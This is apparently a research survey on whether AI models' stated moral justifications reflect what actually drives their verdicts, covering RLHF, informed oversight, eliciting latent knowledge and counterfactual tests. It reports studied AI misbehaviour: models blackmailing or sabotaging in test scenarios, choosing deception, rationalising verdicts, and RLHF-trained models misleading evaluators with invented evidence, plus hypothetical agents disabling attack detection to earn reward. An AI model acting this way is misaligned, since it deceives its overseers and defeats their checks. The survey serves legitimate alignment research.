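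Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact about it. A Llama model updated its stated assessment in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after. This is good evidence that the model's reasons respond to the answers it is given. But Model B's paragraph about the tenant's savings could also change correctly when the savings change, even if its verdict still depended on the letters. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the justifications reflect how the model decides.

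DeCert thus rewards something close to soundness, which may be what a developer wants most. But the check depends on language models to find the important differences and verify the claims, and on weights chosen in advance. Experts can roughly agree on the weights for a coding answer, but would find it much harder to agree on how much a landlord's right to the rent should count against a tenant's hardship.

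### From better explanations to better conduct

The experiments with reward models leave open whether learning good reasons changes how a model acts. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional tests in which Claude Sonnet 4, working on its own, could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

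The researchers generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to act openly, and removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts, the assistant discussed its ethical reasons more. Training on the best set of them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Since the assistant always resisted in both the old and new transcripts, the explanations seem to account for much of the further drop.

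In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, a situation quite unlike the tests. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and either one reduced misbehaviour on the tests to around 1%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on the test-like scenarios improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have been falsely reassured.

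This is the most encouraging evidence that training on explanations can generalise beyond the trained cases, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Rewriting may improve the advice and its tone as well as the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation shown to the user, because they had turned off the model's separate thinking before it answers. Their results show that training on such explanations changes the model's conduct, but not that an explanation it gives later causes its actions.

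Another of their findings suggests some caution about a model's statements of its values. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model. A model may be able to describe the right values accurately as those of a character called Claude but be less ready to state them as its own.

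Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, Lindsey was more sceptical in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice dataset, which was one of many that Kutasov and colleagues tried on older models. But a developer who has taught a model to explain its eviction verdicts well should test its conduct in other contexts before relying on it.

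Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Rewards for stated reasons can depend only on what a model writes. If a model can compare the hardship of two parties, or the politeness of their letters, without writing anything down, it needs its written reasons less to reach a verdict.

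## Moral verdicts given before and after the reasoning

Samway and colleagues studied how written reasoning affects moral verdicts, using 85 language models and 640 versions of the trolley problem. In each version, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the model must choose which of two people or groups to save. The cases vary the people's age, gender, social status and fitness and the size of each group, so the choice may be between a boy and an elderly man, or between one doctor and five criminals. One prompt told the model to think step by step and then decide, while the other told it to decide and then give its reasoning.

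### Fewer lives saved, more talk of results

After reading about 100 responses, the researchers listed 16 kinds of reason. Eight are consequentialist, meaning that they appeal to results, such as saving the most lives or saving whoever will contribute most to society. The other eight are deontological, meaning that they appeal to duties, rights or rules, such as treating everyone as equal. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the reasons in each response in order of relevance. The first label counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. The score is then

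$$G = p_C - p_D,$$

where $p_C$ is the consequentialist share of the reasons and $p_D$ the deontological share. It runs from −1, if all the reasons are deontological, to 1, if all are consequentialist.

The utility score covers only cases where one group is larger. It is the number of extra lives the model saved divided by the number it could have saved. A model that always saves the larger group scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores about 0.5.

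| Average over models | Reasons first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist minus deontological reasons | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Utility | 0.792 | 0.641 |

When models decided before reasoning, they saved fewer lives but appealed to consequences more often. These findings are compatible because consequentialist reasons include more than the number of lives saved. A model that saves one doctor and lets five criminals die can argue that the doctor will do more for society. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first rely on learned associations with words like "doctor" and then construct a consequentialist case for the result. They also describe reasons written before the verdict as mostly deontological, but the average of 0.052 is slightly consequentialist.

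Reasons written first also tracked the verdicts better. For each kind of reason, Samway and colleagues compared how often different models used it with how often those models saved the larger group, and the correlations were generally much stronger when the reasons came first. A model that has just written that five lives outweigh one will probably continue with a matching verdict, whereas several reasons usually fit a verdict already given. The researchers conclude that reasons written first are probably more faithful, though they say they cannot establish causality.

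A correlation across models is weak evidence about any one of them. More capable models may both mention the number of lives and save the larger group, without the mention causing the choice. Careless answers could also explain part of the result. A model that always picks option A scores about 0.5 on utility whatever it writes, so if models do this more often when they have to answer immediately, both the utility score and the correlations will fall.

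Even when a model writes its reasons first, its verdict may not match them. One model, choosing whether to save five men or five homeless people, wrote that it might be marginally better to save the group of higher social standing, then saved the homeless people. One of Gemini's labels for this reasoning was "save the underprivileged", although the text leaned the other way. Gemini's labels are therefore an imperfect record of what the models wrote, though overall they agreed fairly well with those of two graduate students (an F1 score of 0.82).

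### The order changed the verdicts too

The rise from 0.052 to 0.230 is not a clean measure of the rationalisation that deciding first produces, because the models were also defending different verdicts. The verdict-first machine described earlier cites hardship twice as often when it finds for the tenant. If a new prompt raises the tenant's share of its verdicts from 60% to 80%, the machine will cite hardship in 81% of disputes instead of 72%, even though it explains each kind of verdict as before. A better comparison would use only cases where a model gave the same verdict in both orders.

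The two prompts also used different headings for the reasons, with "Scratchpad" in the reason-first prompt and "Reasoning" in the decision-first prompt. The researchers had first tried "Scratchpad" in both, but the models overwhelmingly wrote the scratchpad first even when the prompt placed it after the decision. Some of the shift could come from the change of heading, because "Scratchpad" suggests rough working and "Reasoning" suggests an explanation for a reader.

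Samway and colleagues paired six models specially trained in reasoning with similar ordinary models that gave their reasons before their verdicts. Five of the six gave more consequentialist reasons than their partners. QwQ 32B, for example, scored 0.18, while its partner scored −0.09. Thinking before deciding evidently doesn't move every model's reasons towards duty.

### Newer models

The newest models in that study date from spring 2025. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five later models with thinking mode off and on: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, giving a verdict and naming the ethical theory behind it. Turning on thinking changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, and in 6% to 9% for the others. The named theory changed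 in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

Madur takes this to show that thinking changes the label on the rationale more often than it changes the verdict. That may be right, but there were six labels and only two verdicts, so a label had more ways to change. Labels also changed on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios when the same model was rerun in the same mode, so much of the difference may be noise. Claude's thinking averaged only 33 tokens, so this is a weak test of long deliberation. None of the experiments in this section covers the leading models of late 2026.

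Other evidence suggests that the reasoning a model writes before its verdict can affect that verdict. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, describe a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. To find out why, the researchers had nine reasoning models read dilemmas in one language and reason in the other. Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, about twice the effect of changing the language of the story (3.5 points). However, the instruction to reason in Chinese also described the model as a native Chinese speaker, which could have influenced the verdict directly.

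In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models choices between honesty and deception. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and you will lose a raise if you correct the mistake. Models chose honesty more often when they reasoned first. The researchers then removed the decision from one model's reasoning and had Gemini 3 Flash predict it. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when the model had chosen honesty but only about 53% of the time when it had chosen deception, which Yuan and colleagues describe as no better than chance.

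That description understates how much the reasoning revealed about the choice. Half the sample was deceptive, and for every 53 deceptive choices Gemini predicted correctly, it mistook only about three honest ones for deceptive. Its predictions of deception were therefore right about 95% of the time. Its predictions of honesty were right only about 67% of the time, because nearly half the deceptive choices followed reasoning that read like preparation for an honest one.

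### Mature moral language

Models can also give reasons that are more principled than the actions they choose. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scored the reasons that 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, gave on six classic dilemmas. It used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to universal ethical principles (stage 6). About half of human adults reason mainly at stage 4, which emphasises rules and social order, and about a fifth reach stage 5 or 6. Of the models' responses, 86% were at stage 5 or 6. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model whose size the paper lists, averaged 5.17.

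The models' stated reasons mostly matched their chosen actions (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.61). But some models repeatedly gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained for reasoning. Kasat and colleagues call the general pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned from training how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that normally produces it.

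This evidence is limited because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. People could favour or oppose the theft with either stage 1 or stage 6 reasoning, so whether an action contradicts a stage 6 reason depends on what the reason was. Language models did the scoring, and no human annotators checked it. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge a possible circularity, since the language of the highest stages resembles what alignment training rewards.

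Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, take a more favourable view of the same fluency. They asked models to list the points that a good analysis of each of 100 dilemmas should cover, as philosophers had already done. Lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence of real moral competence, which it is, as far as recognising considerations goes. But Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, captured 81%. If almost any model can list the relevant considerations, their presence in a justification is little evidence of which ones influenced the verdict.

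### The same conflict told differently

If a verdict changes but the morally relevant facts don't, something else must have influenced it. The largest study of such changes, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each post and several rewritten versions of it.

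Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again. Retelling the conflict in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang, changed 24.3%. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%, but in a smaller sample in which the four kinds of verdict were equally common. Verdicts that nobody was at fault change far more easily than verdicts against the other person, so the order would probably have a smaller effect on an ordinary mix of posts. Still, asking for the explanation first changed 21% of GPT-4.1's verdicts in that sample, although repeating the same question changed only 3.9%.

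In one post, a man described trying to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious, and ended by asking whether he was in the wrong. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Claude 3.7 wrote that he was "paternalistic", and DeepSeek that he had failed to respect her autonomy. His conduct was the same in both versions, so it alone cannot explain the change. His lack of doubt might be a fair reason to think worse of him, but these explanations cited his conduct.

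The explanations stayed about as confident when the story was told differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured confidence by counting words such as "clearly" and subtracting the number of words such as "perhaps". Third-person versions raised this score by an average of 0.082 per 100 words, or less than one word in a thousand. The researchers call this a substantial shift towards confidence, but a reader is unlikely to notice it. The average also includes verdicts that didn't change, so it doesn't measure how confident the models were about the ones that did.

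A faithful explanation should change when the verdict does, so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva go too far when they conclude that explanations are rationalisations because they change along with the verdicts. The tea case is better evidence of rationalisation because the new explanation relies on facts that were present all along.

Changes to the prompt or the text also altered 19.4% of the verdicts from four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude with extended thinking. These models checked their conclusions most often in the scenarios where verdicts were least stable, probably because they check more when a case is hard. People's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether the effect is larger in models.

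### Acting against a stated judgment

A model's moral verdict about somebody else may also differ from what it does in that person's place. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this with 248 scenarios. In one, a hospital employee called Dana must report the average emergency-room wait, which was 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently picked the honest figure when asked which option Dana should choose. When it was told "You are Dana" and asked for only the letter of an option, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

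In 19% of the scenarios that Reblitz-Richardson selected for this analysis, OLMo-3 usually took an action it had judged wrong. He chose these scenarios partly because the model was tempted in them, so the figure is not a general rate. The rate was still 10% when he removed the incentive, so the incentive does not explain all of these cases. One likely reason is that the model could reason before judging but had to act immediately, so the experiment also compared answers given with and without reasoning.

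On a larger set of scenarios, pressure widened the gap between action and judgment, measured by the probability of the wrong option, by 1.8 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 2.8 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had no detectable effect on the gap in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B run without reasoning. All five are small open models. Tulu 3 and the Llama model started from the same pretrained weights, so their later training must account for the difference between them.

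Reblitz-Richardson then had the two affected models reason about what was at stake before acting. In the control condition, the models restated the situation at similar length without evaluating it. Compared with the control, reasoning lowered the probability of the wrong action by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo-3, whose reasoning usually hit the length limit, and by 35 points in Llama. In OLMo-3, a single sentence naming the relevant norm had about a third of the effect. Reasoning also helped when there was no pressure, so it seems to restrain wrong actions in general.

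Deliberation mainly restores obedience to the stated rule. In another 264 scenarios, following a written approval procedure would let an absent third party suffer a loss. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect that person in 54% of cases without reasoning but only 25% with it. The model's separate, considered judgment usually matched the action it chose after reasoning, so reasoning brought its actions more in line with its own judgment but led it to protect fewer people. Reblitz-Richardson checked ten of these scenarios himself and chose to break the rule in nine.

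### Haidt and moral dumbfounding

Psychologists were arguing about reasons that follow verdicts long before anyone tested language models. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Jonathan Haidt proposed that most moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that people usually reason afterwards, to defend the judgment to others. He compared a person reasoning about morality to a lawyer defending a client, whereas rationalist theories had pictured a judge looking for the truth. Haidt called his account social intuitionism because he thought people seldom change their own minds by private reasoning but often change one another's intuitions by talking.

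Haidt's most famous evidence came from interviews that he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy conducted around 2000 and never formally published. They told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many students condemned this and gave reasons, such as the risk of a disabled child. The interviewer pointed out that the story ruled each reason out. Some students then admitted that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but still insisted that it was. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding.

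Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman objected in 2015 that many people don't believe the story. Someone who thinks incest would probably harm the siblings, whatever the story stipulates, has a good reason to condemn it. Others think incest is wrong in itself, which is also a reason. After excluding people who endorsed either view, Royzman and his colleagues found hardly anyone who was dumbfounded.

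Even real dumbfounding would not show that the original judgment lacked a good basis. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser found in 2006 that people judged harm used as a means to an end to be worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Many could not state that distinction when asked to justify their answers, although philosophers have defended it for centuries. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom raised a different objection to Haidt in 2003, arguing that earlier reasoning can shape later intuitions. Max Radin's judge, whose outlook owes much to decades of legal rules, is an example. A model's immediate verdicts could likewise reflect arguments in its training data.

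The comparison with models has limits. Yuan and colleagues note that people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate, whereas their models became more honest. Dumbfounding also requires people to run out of reasons and admit it. Models that can list most of a philosopher's considerations may never run out, so their fluency isn't evidence that they decide on better grounds than Haidt's students did.

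Cillian McHugh and colleagues answered Royzman in 2020 by arguing that endorsing a reason when an experimenter offers it doesn't show that the judgment rested on it. The same argument applies to models. Their stricter test required people to state the reason themselves and apply it consistently. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark because of the risk of harm, for example, should also condemn other activities with similar risks. Many of the people whom Royzman would have excluded failed this test.

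## Justifications trained to win approval

Training on human approval rewards a model for giving convincing reasons, because raters tend to prefer answers whose justifications convince them. Haidt's students, by contrast, gained little by convincing the interviewer. The approval reward depends only on the rater's impression, so it doesn't require a list of correct reasons, as a reward for matching experts' reasons would.

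Convincing reasons are often true, so a developer might hope to get true reasons by rewarding convincing ones. Whether that works depends on how much the overseer can find out without the model's help.

### Informed oversight

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described what he called the informed oversight problem, with plagiarism as one of his examples. Suppose a developer wants an agent to produce original art and rewards it when an overseer likes the result. The agent can paint something new or copy an obscure work with a few changes. The overseer sees only the finished painting and can't recognise a copy without knowing which works the agent drew on. If copying is easier than painting something new, the reward favours copying.

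The overseer may lack this knowledge even if it is more intelligent than the agent. Arbital's entry *Informed oversight*, from the same year, states the requirement more exactly. Let $U(y)$ be the real value of an output $y$ and $B(y)$ the reward the overseer gives it. Pursuing $B$ is equivalent to pursuing $U$ only if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent cannot foresee the overseer's mistakes. This condition fails when an agent has copied a painting and knows that the overseer's estimate is too high.

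If the agent takes its sources from an external store of pictures, the overseer can check which ones it opened. But if the agent memorised the pictures during training, they are somewhere in its parameters and are much harder to find.

As with the painting, an eviction verdict of "for the tenant" reads the same whether Model A or Model B produced it.

### Asking the agent to explain itself

In a later online discussion with Christiano, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't just give a low rating to any action whose rationale it did not understand. If that was too restrictive, Dai suggested, the agent could produce an explanation with each action, and the overseer could use the explanation as a hint when judging the action.

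Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an overseer who rejects all such actions will end up with a less capable agent than its competitors have. He also saw two problems with the explanations. The overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and an agent seeking approval has no incentive to give one. And some of what the agent has learned may come only from complicated regularities in its training data, which a hint may not be enough to convey.

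Dai answered that an overseer could approve an action after seeing that it worked, and that the explanation could point to the record. Christiano thought this brought the original problem back, because the agent might know why an action that appeared to work had not worked. He gave the example of an AI that protects a computer network and earns a reward whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack. It can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them.

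Another participant described an agent that searches for plans that serve a harmful goal but look good to the overseer when presented with a normal explanation. Asking for explanations does not stop this agent, since it already searches for plans that it can explain normally. Dai objected that further training should favour a similar agent that cares more about looking good and less about the harmful goal. The other participant agreed in theory but said that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the best possible agent. Dai worried instead that an agent trained hard enough to look good would find flaws in how the overseer evaluates it.

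Christiano did not think it obvious that rewarding an agent for convincing the overseer encourages the right behaviour, even if the agent is allowed to explain itself. He knew of no argument that it would, but his conclusion leaves open the possibility that it often does.

For legal verdicts, Dai's proposal has the same limit as the test of an opinion that "won't write". Both stop only verdicts that nobody can justify. Model B can write an acceptable paragraph about hardship in 90 of its 100 disputes, so Dai's rule does not stop those verdicts.

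### Paying for unwelcome information

Christiano considered adding a reward for informative explanations. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the two parts of such a reward can conflict. If an explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of an action, the agent gets more reward by withholding it, or by choosing actions that are easy to explain but not necessarily good.

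Suppose the reward is the overseer's approval after reading the explanation plus $\lambda$ times the information in it. Model B's paragraph about hardship earns 0.9 for approval and nothing for information. Admitting that it went by the letters would earn 0.2 for approval and 1 for information. The admission earns more reward only if $0.2 + \lambda > 0.9$, so $\lambda$ must exceed 0.7. But according to a comment on the Arbital entry, with $\lambda$ that high, an agent that also picks the action will start picking actions for the information they offer. Model B could give unusual verdicts because admitting the reasons for them would earn the information reward.

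Saunders proposes that the overseer score the action before reading its explanation, but in light of all earlier explanations, and reward the explanation only for new information. Model B now gets 0.9 for the verdict either way and an extra $\lambda$ for the admission, so admitting earns a higher score for any positive $\lambda$. The overseer then knows to look at the letters, and the next verdict for a polite landlord with little to lose scores badly. Training treats each case separately, so the model gains nothing by withholding an admission now to protect its later verdicts.

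The proposal requires the model to be able to explain its habits in a way that carries over to other cases. Saunders admits that a model may be able to deceive before it can explain the deception well enough. Training would also be harder because each kind of explanation is rewarded only once. The overseer also has to know whether an admission is true, since otherwise a model could collect the reward by inventing faults.

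### Reporting what a model knows or what a reader would believe

An overseer could also train a model to answer questions about another model's knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might leave the diamond in place, but others might let a thief take it and put a false image in front of the camera. The predictor has to take the false image into account to predict the video correctly.

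Developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on situations simple enough that people can be confident of the answer, hoping it will stay honest in complicated ones.

A reporter can do well in this training in at least two ways. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the room into terms that people use. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that. In the simple situations people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. When the diamond is gone but a clever plan has made the video still show it, the translator reports that it is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

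Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in the loss rules out the simulator, not that training will find it. They add that if the people who label the training data ever make a mistake, the simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

That remark matters for stated reasons. Suppose a developer trains a reporter to say why Model B decided each of 100 eviction disputes, and overseers label the reason for each after reading the file and the verdict. In the 90 disputes where the politer side would also suffer more, they answer "hardship". A direct translator would give the actual reason, "politeness", and lose marks on all 90, while a human simulator would match every label. With Model A, which does decide by hardship, the two reporters would tie. The training therefore penalises the faithful answer unless the judge decides the way its overseers assume.

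The analogy with the vault is weaker in other respects. Christiano and colleagues chose facts that are "not philosophically fraught", such as whether a camera shows what is really in the room. Whether a tenant ought to keep her home may not be a fact of that kind, in which case there is no latent knowledge of the right verdict for a reporter to translate. But there are still facts about which reasons produced the verdict, since whether a ruder letter would have changed Model B's verdict doesn't depend on the nature of morality.

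These facts are harder to extract than facts about the diamond, though. The predictor must represent the tampering to predict the video. Model B must also represent how polite each letter is, but it can decide by politeness without representing that it does so. A reporter might find the tone of both letters in the model's internal state and still have to work out how the tone affected the decision. Christiano and colleagues avoid such questions by asking only about the outside world, not about what the AI is trying to do.

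Developers could get honest labels by training each judge on a rule they chose, such as deciding by politeness or by hardship, because they would then know how each judge decides. The same question of generalisation arises, since a reporter trained on these judges may not be accurate about a judge that learned its own rule.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The concern about approval was mostly theoretical until Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on tasks with answer keys. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the main task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People recruited on a freelancing site, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.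 They had the passage too, but not nearly enough time to read all of it, so they had to rely partly on the model's argument.

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people who judged arguments of this kind carefully, with no time limit. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. In a third experiment, another model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

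| Training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

Training barely improved the model's answers. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the specialised reward model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With that reward model, evaluators did worse than chance, even though they earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for an incorrect one.

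That row of the table also suggests that the model's arguments became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more persuasive. Errors rose by almost 16 points but approval by only 6. If the model's accuracy hardly changed, people must also have rejected more of its right answers.

Wen and colleagues learned from evaluators' feedback that the trained model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments, some of which contained subtle errors about cause and effect. Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone. A probe that detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly did no better than chance on this one. The model may have had no internal sign of deceit, or its sign may have differed from the sabotaged model's.

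These were small models by the standards of 2026, and the time limits were strict. Later work has found a similar pattern with other measures. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), named for language produced without regard for truth, reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and paltering (misleading somebody with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how such drift can begin in the preference data and pass through the reward model into behaviour.

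The answer keys exposed the problem in these reading and programming tasks. A developer who trained a model on eviction disputes and saw approval rise by 9 points would have no answer key to check the rise against, and would probably count it as an improvement.

### Approval of moral advice

Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. These ratings are good evidence that the model's justifications are plausible, but like other ratings, they don't show what produced either the model's advice or Appiah's.

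Raters' approval may not reflect a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer rating questions without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. They note that this is common for the value judgments that matter most in alignment. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's view of whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Many majorities therefore depended on people who answered inconsistently, though this doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right.

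Raters like these are especially easy to sway with a convincing justification. A good paragraph about hardship may persuade a rater who has never thought about late rent that hardship should decide the case. The rater then approves of the model's answer because of a preference that the model's own text created.

Users add another pressure, because they often have a stake in the verdict. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer responses that match a user's beliefs. It also cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models supported both sides of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they received. If a landlord and a tenant each describe the same dispute to such a model, both may get a well-argued verdict in their favour and approve of it, although at most one of the verdicts can be right.

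### When the accurate explanation is unpleasant

An explanation can also lose approval by including too much. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of why social media posts are offensive. One post in its data jokes that dark humour is like a job, because not everyone gets it. To show readers what is wrong with the joke, an explanation has to mention the stereotype that associates certain racial groups with unemployment.

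The SBIC-Explain dataset contains four language models' explanations of about 31,000 posts. Each model explained each post in three versions. For the first, it received only the post. For the second, it also received people's judgment of whether the post was offensive, and for the third, the targeted group and the stereotype behind the post as well. Two existing reward models ranked the third version above the second only 23% and 28% of the time. Human raters preferred the third version for 59% of the offensive posts in a sample.

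The reward models seem to have penalised unpleasant language. They did not simply reward explanations for containing less information, since they usually scored the middle version above the barest. Scores were higher when the wording was less offensive and lower when the sentiment was more negative, and sanitised explanations received 37% higher rewards on average. Developers often train reward models to discourage offensive text, and these models apparently did not distinguish using a stereotype from reporting one.

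The evidence for human preferences is weaker than the evidence for the reward models' preferences. It covers 200 posts, many annotations failed quality checks, and only 21% of the comparisons on offensive posts put all three versions in the expected order, compared with about 17% by chance. Vecchi and colleagues trained their own reward model to prefer the fullest version. It chose that version over the middle one 79% of the time, noticeably more often than people did, so the training replaced one fixed preference with another.

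Vecchi and colleagues use "explanatory fidelity" to mean how well an explanation fits the post, which is closer to soundness than to faithfulness. Their models received the stereotype from human annotators and did not have to report how they had reached a verdict of their own. Still, if a moderation model removes the joke because it recognises the stereotype, a vague statement that the post contains inappropriate content may receive a higher reward than naming the stereotype would. The reward would then discourage a faithful and sound reason because that reason is uncomfortable to read.

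### When approval does reward true reasons

People who approve of a reason often do so because it is true, and they can sometimes check. A model that writes that the tenant has no savings risks losing approval if the file contains her bank statement. Let $t$ be the approval that a true reason earns, $f$ the approval that a more attractive false one earns if nobody notices, and $c$ the chance that the overseer catches the falsehood. If a false reason earns nothing once caught, the true one pays better when

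$$t > (1-c)f.$$

With $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.9$, the overseer has to catch more than a third of the falsehoods. That seems realistic when the falsehoods are about a bank balance or the date of a notice. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could in principle have checked every quotation, but they had only three minutes to check a long passage, which kept $c$ low. Giving them more time, or a tool that finds each quotation in the passage, would raise $c$.

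Checking claims one at a time will not catch paltering, because a landlord's lawyer can mislead without writing anything false. The overseer also needs to learn what the justification left out. When a claim is about what influenced the verdict, reading the file hardly raises $c$. Model B's statement that the tenant has no savings may be true, relevant and easy to verify, and training for approval will reward it for all three even though the savings did not influence the verdict.

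The examples in the Arbital entry help explain which claims an agent can prove. Suppose an agent fills in part of a Sudoku grid and says its entries belong to a full solution. The overseer may be unable to tell whether this is true, but the agent can prove it by showing the rest of the solution, so the overseer can reward it for doing so. Now suppose the agent produces a picture of a cat and says it contains no hidden message. Someone who finds a message can prove the agent wrong, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. According to the comment on the entry, realistic questions have many arguments on both sides, and the difficulty is getting the agent to reveal the negative ones.

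"The landlord gave ten days' notice and the statute requires thirty" is a claim like the Sudoku solution, and it is reasonable to train a model to make such claims by rewarding a careful overseer's approval. "The tone of the letters made no difference" is like the claim about the cat picture. A written justification can't prove it, even if the model is honest, but opposite verdicts on two files that differ only in the letters' tone would be strong evidence against it.

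## Testing whether a stated reason made a difference

An overseer who suspects that the tone of the letters affected the verdict can write a second version of the file. The facts of the dispute stay the same, but the tenant's polite letter becomes rude and the landlord's rude letter becomes polite. The model then judges both versions. This is a counterfactual test, in which the overseer changes one feature of a case and checks whether the verdict changes as the stated reasons imply.

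If the hardship a model cites is a reason for its verdict, the verdict shouldn't change when only the tone does, but it should sometimes change when the tenant's savings do. Either prediction can fail, because a model may rely on something it never mentions or mention something it never uses. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unmentioned cause. Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, although the show was just as famous.

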